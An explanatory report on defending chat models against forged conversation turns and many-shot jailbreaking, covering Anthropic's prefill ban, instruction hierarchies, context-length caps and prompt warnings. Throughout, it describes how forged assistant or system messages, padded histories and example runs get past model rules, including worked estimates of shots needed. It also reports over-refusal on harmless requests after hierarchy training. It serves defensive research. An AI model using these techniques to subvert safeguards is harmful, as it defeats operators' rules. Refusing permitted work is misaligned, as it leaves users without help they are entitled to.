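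The section on prefill in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives no reason for the ban. One possible reason is that a model can't reason before answering if the client has already begun the answer. Even on earlier models, Anthropic did not allow prefill while thinking was on. But the newer models also reject prefill when thinking is off, so this can't be the whole explanation. Safety is another plausible reason, since prefill lets a client skip the point at which a model would normally refuse.

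The suggested substitute for prefilling, a system prompt instruction to begin the reply with certain words, is safer in that Claude can decline to follow it, whereas prefilled words are already part of the reply. The protection is narrow, because the API still accepts the same words in a finished assistant message earlier in the conversation.

Removing prefilling broke working software. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that there had been "No deprecation period, just gone." The developer published a small program that intercepts a prefilled message and turns it into an instruction to start the reply with that exact text. ProAndMax reports that the output is the same, but an instruction is a weaker guarantee than prefilling, so a program that expects the reply to start with an opening bracket may occasionally fail.

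For data formats, structured outputs are a firmer substitute, because the API constrains the reply to a format the developer specifies. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use structured outputs on Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic tells them to check the output in their own code.

### What honest developers have to change

Preserved thinking still allows some legitimate uses, such as putting sample answers at the start of a conversation or importing an old chat, because the API does not check who wrote an assistant message that has no thinking block. Changing the earlier part of a conversation and then sending back thinking from a later turn causes problems. Anthropic offers alternatives to most of the common edits.

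| What developers do | Why | What Anthropic offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Replace older turns with a summary (compaction) | The conversation has become too long or expensive | Compaction on Anthropic's servers (beta) |
| Insert a reminder and delete it after one turn | The model needs to know something only for now, such as that the user can't see a tool's output | A system message that applies to one turn but stays in the record (beta) |
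| Add or remove tools | The task has moved to a new stage | Tool changes partway through a conversation (beta) |
| Rewrite the system prompt | The instructions have changed | A new system message at the point where the change applies |

Anthropic expects compaction by the client to be the most common reason for software to need changes. Compaction causes the error when a program summarises the older turns but keeps the last few word for word, including their thinking blocks, which then follow a summary instead of the messages that originally came before them. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many model providers, notes that a conversation reduced to one summary and a new user message never triggers the error, because no thinking blocks remain.

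The permitted form of compaction also allows fabrication, because the client writes the summary and the API cannot compare it with the conversation it replaces. If the customer's software writes that the shop promised 40% off, the model has no other account of what the shop said.

An application may get its list of tools from another company's server through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. With Fable 5.2, a change to that list between two requests counts as an edit unless the developer has fixed the list in advance. If the other company adds a tool during a customer's conversation, the next request could therefore fail even though the developer's own code hasn't changed.

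The check also complicates the sensible practice of deleting passwords, personal data or planted instructions from a conversation. Anthropic tells developers who do this to also remove every thinking block after the point where the text first appeared. This is reasonable, since the encrypted reasoning may repeat the text, but it means that deleting one early password can require removing most of the model's earlier thinking.

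After an error, resending the same request won't help, and correcting the code isn't enough if the stored conversation still contains the edit. A developer who needs to keep a service running can have the API drop the blocks, but Anthropic describes this as a stopgap because it can raise the number of tokens the model generates, which the customer pays for. Anthropic recommends running a test session with that setting, logging every block the API drops and fixing the edit behind each mismatch.

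Developers whose tools run on customers' own API keys can easily miss the problem, because their own accounts are probably older, and edits that work for them on Fable 5.1 may fail for a new customer. OpenRouter, an intermediary, reported that enforcement for Fable 5.1 also depended on which provider served the request, and advised developers not to rely on edits succeeding. OpenRouter passes the error on to developers and does not remove thinking blocks for them.

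Developers already had a financial reason to leave old messages alone. If the beginning of a conversation has not changed, the API can reuse its earlier processing from a prompt cache. On Fable 5.2, reading 100,000 tokens from the cache costs 2 cents instead of the ordinary 80 cents. An edit near the start of a long conversation can lose most of that saving, so software designed to save money may need few changes. Anthropic's products, including Claude Code and the Claude website, handle the thinking blocks for their users.

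These defences also limit safety testing by outsiders. Microsoft's test of forged turns depended on writing assistant messages, as did Wang and colleagues' study of whether models notice words inserted into their replies. Preserved thinking still permits much of this work, because a tester can build a history without thinking blocks, but it prevents experiments that keep the model's real reasoning and change the conversation before it. The ban on prefill is more restrictive, because outside researchers can no longer use the public interface to measure how newer Claude models respond to prefill. They have to rely on Anthropic's assessments or study models whose weights are public.

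## Does ranking system, user and tool text protect against forged turns?

A provider that accepts assistant messages from anyone can still train its models to give those messages little weight. An instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between messages by the authority of their source, so the furniture shop's rule that discounts need a code from the manager takes priority over anything the customer writes.

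Ranking text by role protects the shop fairly well against customers who argue with its rules in their own messages. It protects less well against a forged assistant turn, and it fails against a forged system turn because the model gives the forger's instructions the same priority as the shop's.

### Labels in the text, obedience in the weights

This defence lies only partly outside the model. The roles are labels in the text, and no software forces the model to give one role priority over another. The model does so only if its developer has trained it to, which means changing its weights.

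Labels do little if a model has not learned to act on them. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models a rule in the system message and a contradictory one in the user's message. The models followed the system rule in only 4% to 18% of cases. With an added sentence telling the model that it must always follow the rule, the best result was 32%. The researchers raised compliance to as much as 92% without changing the weights, by strengthening the system rule's influence on the model's internal calculations and weakening the user's. This method requires access to the model's internals and a way to locate the two conflicting passages, so an ordinary API customer cannot use it.

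*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Wallace and colleagues, who proposed an order of authority in April 2024 and trained a model to follow it. One rule could then cover jailbreaks, attempts to extract the system prompt, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page redirect the model.

OpenAI publishes its own order in the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has these levels, from highest to lowest:

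1. Root: rules in the Spec that nobody can override, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons.
2. System: OpenAI's other rules and the messages it adds itself.
3. Developer: instructions from the company that built the application.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults, such as tone, that can give way to hints in the conversation.
6. No authority: assistant and tool messages, quoted text, images and attached files.

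OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, so the shop's instructions have developer authority in this scheme. Many researchers combine the system and developer levels into one and call it the system message.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the order in December 2025 or August 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganised the Spec around five values. That revision also updated the chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the basic ranking has probably survived.

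### What authority does an earlier reply have?

In OpenAI's 2025 ranking, earlier assistant messages have no authority. The model should treat any instruction in them as information, unless a message with more authority directs otherwise. OpenAI also tells its models not to let their own previous messages change how they interpret higher-ranking rules.

This is sensible because developers are allowed to write assistant messages themselves. But OpenAI defines the assistant role as text "sampled from the language model", so the label can be false even when a developer has followed the rules.

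Researchers have ranked the model's earlier replies differently. According to *ReIn* (2026), a paper on helping AI agents recover from errors, Wallace and colleagues ranked the model's outputs below the user and above tools. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) treats the conversation history as a separate source and ranks it below the system and user but above tools. *IHDec* (2026) ranks earlier user messages with the current one, but ranks earlier assistant replies lower, alongside untrusted documents. Guo and colleagues trained a model to follow the order system, developer, user, tool, which doesn't include assistant messages.

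Giving assistant messages low authority can lead to a different result from giving them none. In Kariyappa and Suh's definition, an instruction stays in force unless it conflicts with one of higher rank. So if the shop has no rule about discounts, a forged assistant message granting this customer 40% off every order would stand. Under OpenAI's order, the message would have no authority. In practice the shop might lose the money either way, because the model could still take the message as evidence that the shop had promised the discount, and the customer's request to honour that promise does have authority.

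### A forged exception, step by step

Suppose the shop does have its rule about codes. A forged assistant message states that the manager has approved an exception and that this customer needs no code. The customer then asks for the 40% discount.

Guo and colleagues give a formula for which replies the model may produce. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy role i's instructions.

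Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply belongs to both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does

Each role can narrow the choice that the roles above it have left, but it can't remove every option. For the shop, this works out as follows:

1. The system message rules out every reply that grants a discount, because the customer has supplied no code.
2. The customer's message calls for a reply that grants 40%. No such reply is left, so the model should ignore the request.
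3. The forged assistant message either has no authority or ranks below the customer's. It cannot bring back a reply that the system message has ruled out.

The assistant should therefore ask for a code, whoever wrote the exception.

Models do not reliably follow these rankings. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, forged assistant messages worked more often than user messages, although all of these rankings give user messages more authority. Mentioning the manager may also influence a model by itself. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest Llama model that Zeng and colleagues tested, followed the system message in 7% to 11% of conflicts. When they put both rules in the user's message and attributed one to a senior person, such as a chief executive, the model followed that rule in 42% to 51% of conflicts. The comparison is rough because the two tests arrange the text differently, but it suggests that a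 claim of authority in the wording can influence a model more than the message's label does.

A more careful forger would avoid the conflict by claiming that the assistant has already checked the customer's code and found it valid, instead of claiming an exception. This false claim satisfies the shop's rule, and ranking instructions can't test whether it is true. The shop would do better to have its payment software check the code, so that nothing written in the conversation can replace a valid code.

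If the customer can forge a message under the shop's own label, the ranking helps the customer. The invented exception then has the same authority as the real rule, and OpenAI's models should follow the later of two conflicting instructions at the same level, so a perfectly obedient model would grant the discount. More obedience training would not help, because the real and forged messages carry the same label. On OpenAI's API, a message forged under the developer role would still rank below OpenAI's own rules, so the forger could override the shop's discount policy but should not get instructions for a weapon.

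Ranking therefore depends on another measure, such as a stored conversation or a keyed digest, to keep customers from choosing their own labels. A shop that must accept a history it cannot verify could instead put the whole history inside a user message as quoted text, the format OpenAI recommends for untrusted data. Instructions in the history would then have no authority, though its false statements could still mislead the model.

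### How OpenAI trains models to follow the order

In March 2026, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a set of tasks for training models to follow the hierarchy. They used it to train GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

Each task has an instruction from a high-ranking role, a blank space for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the reply. In one task, the system message contains a secret four-digit PIN and the blank is the user's message. The program checks whether the PIN appears in the reply. The tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict, so that a failure shows a problem with following the hierarchy rather than with arithmetic or writing.

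A second language model, without safety guardrails, fills in the blank. It proposes a message, receives the response of the model in training, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries. As the model in training improves, the attacks have to improve too.

The Python programs matter because language models are unreliable graders here. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the system message required every reply to be in JSON, a data format, and the attacker's message contained a fabricated conversation in which an assistant had agreed to stop using JSON. The tested model kept to JSON, but a language model acting as grader graded the attack as successful.

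A model can also score well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a dummy PIN to use in testing, and counted a refusal as a failure.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user message | 84% | 95% |
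| Developer message against user message | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Harmless look-alike requests handled correctly (IH-Challenge) | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless look-alike requests handled correctly (TensorTrust) | 91% | 90% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Competition mathematics | 93% | 94% |
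| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The attacks by human participants are the most convincing evidence. The 127 participants could revise their attacks as often as they liked, and those who succeeded shared a bounty that was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. They made more attempts per task against the trained model, an average of 52 instead of 33, but succeeded less often. When a second copy of the model also checked each reply, their success rate fell to 7.1%.

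An automated attacker, a model that Guo and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to attack the finished model, did better. Its success rate started low but kept climbing, though the check on replies slowed its progress considerably.

The evidence on fabricated histories is indirect. One test used attacks that the model had not seen in training, in which a lower-ranking message contained a fake system message. The trained model resisted these much better. This is encouraging for pasted transcripts, where the false label sits inside text that has a true one. The result doesn't carry over to a forged turn under a real system label, because the model then has no true label to expose the forgery. Guo and colleagues also didn't report a test with forged assistant messages.

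### Where models still fail

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target rather than an account of what its models already do, and explains that training can lag behind it or generalise in unintended ways. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe reported that GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72% of test prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Those prompts cover the whole Spec, not just the ranking, and are everyday requests with no attempt at trickery.

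McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across configurations. On average, models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user over instructions in tool output in only 69.6%. A model that did well on the first kind of conflict did not necessarily do well on the second. Stricter warnings in the prompt helped only some models.

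All of these scenarios have a single user turn, so we can learn little from them about conflicts that span a conversation. *IHEval*, a 2025 benchmark, includes conversation history as one of four sources. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary of it, models performed much worse when the sources conflicted, and explaining the ranking in the prompt helped little.

Kariyappa and Suh adapted IHEval in 2026 to find out where models go wrong. They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the user message that conflicted with it. Then they read the reasoning that the models had written before answering, and assigned each failure to the first step that broke down:

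- Identification: the reasoning leaves out or misstates the relevant instruction.
- Resolution: the reasoning includes both instructions but picks the wrong one.
- Realisation: the reasoning picks the right one, and the reply breaks it anyway.

Failures generally increased as the conversation grew. On rule-following tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly chose the wrong instruction when the two messages were adjacent, but increasingly missed the system instruction as more exchanges separated them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks also came mainly from missing the system instruction. In one safety example, a model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal an access code, then included the code in a summary of its instructions.

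In a simpler test, the system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and the final user message asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one exchange separated the two messages, and in none when eight did. Yet when the researchers asked it whether the messages conflicted, it was almost always right, at every conversation length tested.

The inserted exchanges were harmless, so someone who can forge turns could weaken the shop's rule just by adding polite conversation about sofas. A long chat with an honest customer would have the same effect, so a check for suspicious content would find nothing wrong. One remedy, the sandwich defence, is to repeat the system rule after the lower-ranking text. Guo and colleagues found that this made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. For the model trained on IH-Challenge, such additions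 improved robustness only a little, reduced ability more, and sometimes made both worse.

Kariyappa and Suh instead use the model's ability to detect conflicts. In one version, a second run of the model looks for a conflict while the first writes the reply. If it finds one, the system adds a warning and restarts the reply. In the other version, the model reviews its finished draft and corrects it. The better of the two cut failures on rule-following tasks by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks that adapted to the defence.

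Ranking text by role is also limited by the small number of roles. A provider that stores or signs conversations knows which assistant messages its model wrote, and could in principle rank them above those a client supplied, but it would need more levels than the usual roles offer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow more levels in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. They marked instructions with explicit priority numbers, using up to 12 levels within one message, and did not disguise the conflicts. Even leading models such as GPT-5.4 completed only about 40% of the tasks.

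That score understates how often models followed individual instructions, because a model had to satisfy every winning instruction to pass a task. The coding tasks had six winning instructions on average, and a model that followed each one 86% of the time, independently, would pass about 40% of the tasks (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40). But changing only the format of the priority marks lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. So the shop could give unverified history a separate rank, but it could not count on a current model to respect that rank.

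### Why examples can slip past the ranking

A hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, but many-shot jailbreaking needs no instruction except the final request. Suppose a customer's software adds a hundred invented exchanges in which the assistant grants discounts without asking for a code. None of them contains an instruction to ignore the shop's rule, so they don't change which replies are permitted under Guo and colleagues' formula.

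The last request still conflicts with the system message, so the model should ask for a code. But the examples work through in-context learning, which makes another discount the natural continuation of the text. A model that has learned to reject a user who says the rule no longer applies can still be swayed by a hundred examples in which nobody mentions the rule.

The weakness is greater where no message states a rule. A model often refuses dangerous requests because of its training, even when nothing in the prompt forbids them, so it has no higher-ranking message to compare with the examples. Writing the rule down may help. With a safety policy in the system message, Guo and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 6.6% of cases for the original GPT-5-Mini and 0.7% for the trained version. They did not test many-shot prompts, so it is unknown whether this would hold against a long run of examples.

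A developer could also train a model to treat a consistent run of examples as an implied instruction and give it the low authority of the conversation history. Kariyappa and Suh's definition allows this, since whether a message carries an instruction depends on its context. But a model that discounted all such examples would also ignore sample answers from honest developers.

### What honest users lose

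A model that enforces the hierarchy too strictly will refuse requests even when no instructions conflict. Guo and colleagues measured this by leaving the harmless look-alike requests out of the training. Average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with those requests included, training caused small losses that affect every conversation. The model's chat answers beat o1's less often than before, and its score for a style that users like dropped from 0.46 to 0.40.

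Discounting tool output and documents also causes problems, because users often want a model to follow instructions in them. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's contributor guide. OpenAI changed the Spec in October 2025 so that a model may treat relevant tool output as having implied authority if that fits what the user wants and is unlikely to cause harm. The model should ask first if an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. This is reasonable, but it replaces a fixed ranking with a judgement about relevance, which an attacker can try to influence.

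Developers face the same obstacle. *ReIn* describes a way to insert a recovery plan when an agent's conversation with a customer goes wrong. The plan comes from the application itself, but it counts as tool output and so has the lowest priority. The researchers concluded that the plan could get past the hierarchy if they paired it with a properly defined recovery tool. This is useful for developers, but it also means that the lowest-ranked text can sometimes steer a model if it arrives in the right form.

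Giving earlier replies no authority can also disappoint an honest customer. If the shop's assistant wrongly told someone that no code was necessary, the model should still refuse the discount, because the ranking treats real and forged replies alike. The shop may prefer that outcome, but the customer has a fair complaint. The model also can't ignore earlier replies entirely, because it needs them to help a customer who asks for "the second table you mentioned". Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 Spec has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Relying more on the conversation for that purpose would give people more to gain by forging it.

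## What does a limit on context length achieve?

Many-shot jailbreaking relies on many examples rather than an instruction to ignore the rules, so it needs a long prompt. If a server accepts at most 10,000 tokens, a prompt can hold about 50 invented exchanges of 200 tokens each, regardless of how their roles are labelled. A low enough limit would therefore stop long runs of examples, but it would not stop a short fabricated history. It would also rule out most of what people now do with million-token prompts.

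### How the attack grows with the number of examples

In their 2024 tests, Anil and colleagues recorded the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful reply. They used the logarithm of that probability because it reveals progress even while successes are too rare to count. On average, the results followed a power law:

−log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative log-likelihood. It is zero when the model is certain to give the harmful reply, and it grows as the reply becomes less likely. The other symbols mean:

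- n is the number of shots.
- C sets the starting height of the curve. A higher C means that the model is less likely to comply after only a few examples.
- α is the rate at which the model learns from the examples. A higher α makes the curve fall faster.
- K is the level that the curve approaches but never goes below, however many examples the attacker adds.

In "Many-shot Jailbreaking", the longest prompts sent to Claude 2.0, the main model tested, ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rate of harmful replies had not levelled off at that length. On a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 fabricated exchanges were enough to make all five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, adopt the harmful behaviour.

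The researchers also found that larger Claude 2.0 models tended to have a higher α. Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve, so a model that learns faster from harmless examples may also need fewer harmful ones.

### When a cap of 200,000 tokens helps

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let K be 0, α be 0.5 and C be 32, and suppose that the attack counts as successful once the negative log-likelihood falls to 2. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to a probability of about 13.5% for the harmful reply. Solving the formula for n gives the number of shots required:

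n = (C ÷ 2)^(1/α) = 16² = 256

At 200 tokens per shot, the prompt is about 51,000 tokens, well within the cap. The table shows the effect of changing C or α. Its last column gives the probability of the harmful reply when the attacker uses all 1,000 shots that fit under the cap.

| Case | Shots needed | Tokens needed | Probability at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 32, α = 0.5 | 256 | 51,200 | 36% |
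| C doubled to 64 | 1,024 | 204,800 | 13.2% |
| α halved to 0.25 | 65,536 | 13.1 million | 0.3% |
| C halved to 16 | 64 | 12,800 | 60% |

Doubling C represents ordinary safety training, which Anil and colleagues found raised C but left α largely unchanged. The attack now needs slightly more shots than the cap allows, but this gives little protection, because the attacker can still reach a probability of 13.2%, almost the 13.5% that counts as success. The cap does prevent a stronger attack, since a million-token window would hold 5,000 shots and raise the probability to 40%.

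This protection is easy to lose, because Anil and colleagues found that combining many-shot jailbreaking with a second technique could reduce the number of shots needed. If the second technique halves C, an attack on the trained model needs only 256 shots, the same number as before the training. Against an untrained model, the combined attack needs only 64 shots, and a cap low enough to exclude them would also exclude most long documents.

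Halving α helps far more, because the attack then needs about 13 million tokens, more than a million-token window can hold. The cap still helps somewhat here, lowering the attacker's best chance from 2.2% to 0.3%. Whether developers can lower α is disputed. Anil and colleagues trained models on attacks of up to ten shots and found no lasting change in α. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on such attacks, paired with suitable refusals, substantially flattened the curve. Raising K would also help, since with K at 3 the probability could never exceed 5%, even in an unlimited window.

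In their announcement, Anil and colleagues called a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but they wanted a solution that let users keep the benefits of longer inputs. Only a very short window would prevent the attack entirely. The 4,000-token windows common at the start of 2023 would hold 20 of these shots, which gives a probability of 0.08% in the first case and 2.8% if a second technique halves C. Anil and colleagues preferred to change the prompt instead, for example by adding warning text.

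### What users would lose

Providers have since allowed longer contexts. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and even the smaller Haiku 5.5 windows of a million tokens. In October 2026 it also raised the maximum request size from 32 to 128 megabytes, though this probably matters more for images and documents than for text. Price is no substitute for a limit, since the 51,200-token prompt in the example would cost about 41 cents at Fable 5.2's rate of $8 per million input tokens.

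Long context windows measurably help AI agents, which may work for hours and accumulate test results, error messages and failed attempts. In *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers at ByteDance gave agents tasks in areas such as software engineering, science and formal mathematics, with at least 12 hours for each. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 of the tasks with both a 200,000-token window and a million-token one. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 5.8 points higher with the longer window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

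That loss is substantial, given that Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5, the next best model tested, by only 2.9 points after twelve hours on the full set of 134 tasks. The agents with the shorter window could also keep files and notes outside the conversation, so the measured loss is what remained after those workarounds. A server that rejected longer prompts would presumably cause users a larger loss.

The case for very long lists of examples is weaker. Anil and colleagues show that more examples can keep improving a model's predictions on harmless tasks, and they cite other work in which the gains lasted for a very large number of examples. But *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance rose, peaked and then declined as examples accumulated. The accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models built for million-token inputs dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples. When training data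 was scarce, three examples in the prompt matched the result of further training on 5,000. A developer using those models would have lost little from a cap on examples, but a cap on all text would still have blocked long documents.

Some models also handled long inputs much worse than their advertised windows implied. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to simple agent tasks. At that length, Grok 4 Fast, with a stated window of two million tokens, scored zero on harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%. Users of those two models would have lost little from a cap. The *EdgeBench* result, which came from a newer model given useful text instead of random padding, suggests that users lose more from a cap as models get better at using long inputs.

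### Does length alone weaken refusals?

The case for limiting context length is stronger if long prompts weaken a model's safety training whatever they contain, because a filter that looks for harmful examples would miss long prompts without any. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They used 50 requests that the models refused when asked plainly, and repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order.

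To separate length from the number of examples, one study filled the same amount of context with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges. Attack success depended mainly on total length. The attack worked about as well or better when harmless exchanges replaced the harmful ones, especially on the Llama models, and even meaningless text had a similar effect. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is only copying a pattern of compliance.

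Their results don't show attack success rising steadily with prompt length, either. Most of the prompts also contained an instruction designed to undermine the model's safety training. With such an instruction, success peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. With a safe instruction, the models largely resisted until the later rise. A cap of 200,000 tokens would have allowed all of these prompts, and no usable cap could exclude a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

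The effect also varies widely between models. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that long harmless text raised attack success from 24% to 59% on a small Llama 3.1 model but only from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, reached a 50% success rate on Gemini and 12.5% on Mistral 7B.

Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding the context could raise or lower a model's refusal rate. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, either to about 10%, according to the paper's abstract, or by half, according to its results section. Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks at that length, so fewer refusals did not mean more successful attacks.

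Two studies suggest that newer models still have related weaknesses. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that they generally refused harmful requests stated outright. They refused less often when they had to infer the request from scattered pieces of text, particularly in longer contexts. Letting the models reason for longer improved refusals only to a limited extent and used more compute. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, reported getting past GPT-5.4's safety training with a pattern of only a few examples, which is too short for a length limit to stop.

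Many-shot attacks still worked well enough that researchers kept working on defences. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes how harmful examples gradually shift a model's internal representation of a request away from the region associated with refusal, much as further training might. Adding one example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt substantially reduced attack success on open models and models behind an API. All of this work predates Claude Fable 5.2 and the other models released in autumn 2026, so it can't show how they respond to hundreds of invented exchanges.

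Kariyappa and Suh found that a long context can also make a model follow the developer's rules less reliably, even without an attack. A cap low enough to prevent this would cut most ordinary conversations short.

### Limits that cost less

The furniture shop can set a much lower limit than a model provider can. Few customers need more than a few hundred words to ask about a table, so the shop could allow 500 tokens per message and 10,000 per conversation. It needs both limits, because with only the per-message limit, a customer could send the 51,200 tokens of the earlier example in 103 messages. The assistant's real replies would come between those messages and might disrupt the pattern, but the shop shouldn't depend on that.

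The shop should also decide what happens when a conversation reaches the limit. If the server silently drops the oldest messages, an honest customer may lose the details of their order, while an attacker keeps as many recent examples as will fit. Asking the customer to start a new chat avoids this, though it is somewhat annoying for them.

A provider whose customers include programmers and lawyers could limit invented exchanges instead of total context length. If it stores or signs conversations, it could accept up to, say, 20 assistant messages that its model did not write, without limiting the length of genuine conversations. Developers could still supply sample answers, but would need an exception to import a long chat from another provider.

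Dialogue inside a user message is harder to limit, because the limit requires a definition of dialogue. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* suggests removing "user" and "assistant" labels from the text, on the hypothesis that they make the pattern more noticeable to the model. But the attack also works with other labels, so counting only these would miss some examples. A limit on all dialogue would affect people who want to summarise interviews, edit a play or analyse several hundred support chats. It would also require interpreting the text, as a classifier does, rather than just measuring its length.

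A provider could also set different limits for different users, reserving its longest context windows for established accounts and restricting how many very long prompts a new account may send. The restriction matters because, if each attempt has a 13.2% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about half the time. However, new customers with honest reasons to send long documents would have to wait, and an attacker could open several accounts.

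Many people reach a model through another company's application, so the provider may see thousands of them as one account. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let such companies use a user profile to identify the end customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban one customer without cutting off the whole company. A provider would need something like these profiles to apply limits on context length fairly, though the profiles don't set such limits themselves.

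Compaction summarises a long conversation instead of rejecting it. Reducing a hundred invented exchanges to a few lines of prose removes the repeated pattern that the model could continue. But the summary might still include a false claim, such as that the assistant has always given this customer 40% off, and a large transcript pasted into the newest message would usually reach the model intact.

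## How much does rewriting the prompt reduce attacks?

A server can also change the customer's newest message before the model reads it. It can put a warning around the text, delete the markers that make a pasted transcript look like a real conversation, or have another model reword the whole message. In the best-known result for such methods, which Anthropic announced in April 2024, a warning of about 70 words cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The test did not measure how the warning affected ordinary requests.

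### Where the fall from 61% to 2% comes from

In their announcement, Anil and colleagues credited methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model reads it with reducing attacks. They compared these methods to an earlier Anthropic system that identified questions about elections and added context to them. This suggests that a classifier picked out suspicious prompts and the system changed only those. But in the experiment in their technical paper, they added the same warning to every prompt and used a classifier only to grade the answers. Anthropic may have used a classifier to select prompts in its products, since the announcement mentions mitigations already in place but does not describe them.

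The researchers tested Claude 2.0 on 256 harmful questions from all the categories in their collection, with 8 to 205 invented exchanges before each question. They added a paragraph before the exchanges telling the model that the coming question might be a trick, that it could refuse to answer, and that the question might also be harmless. They also added a one-line reminder after the question.

On questions about deception, with 205 examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without the warnings and 2% with them. The warnings also kept the success rate low in shorter prompts. This is encouraging because the training methods that the same researchers tried only increased the number of examples the attack needed. But a million-token window has room for thousands of examples, and the experiment can't show whether two short warnings would work against that many.

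The 2% may also rest on a single success. The collection had four categories of harm, so if the questions were spread evenly, about 64 concerned deception, and 2% of 64 is about one. With one success in 64 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. The paper also describes no attempt to adapt the attack to the warnings, as a persistent attacker would.

The starting figure of 61% also depends on the questions used. Another part of the team tested the attack on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples and no defence in place, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 in 31% of cases.

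Anil and colleagues left to future work the question of how rewriting the prompt affected ordinary users, and Anthropic said in the announcement that it was still studying the trade-offs. The extra text costs less than a tenth of a cent per request, even on Claude Fable 5.2. A more serious concern is that every honest user's question would reach the model with a note saying it might be a trick, so a nurse asking about overdoses might get more refusals. The sentence about harmless questions was presumably meant to limit this, but nobody can say how well it worked without a test. The sandwich defence, a similar reminder, made GPT-5-Mini slightly less capable, which suggests that this one does some harm too.

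This warning would also do little for the furniture shop. It was an instruction to refuse anything that conflicted with the model's principles, and a 40% discount conflicts only with the shop's pricing. The shop would need its own warning, for example that customers may misreport what the assistant promised, and would have to test it separately.

### Why examples of refusal did less

Anil and colleagues also tried using in-context learning as a defence. They recorded Claude 2.0's refusals of 20 other harmful questions, checked them by hand and put the question-and-refusal pairs before the attack. If a model copies the pattern in its prompt, a run of refusals should make another refusal more likely. In the deception test, adding the refusals lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%.

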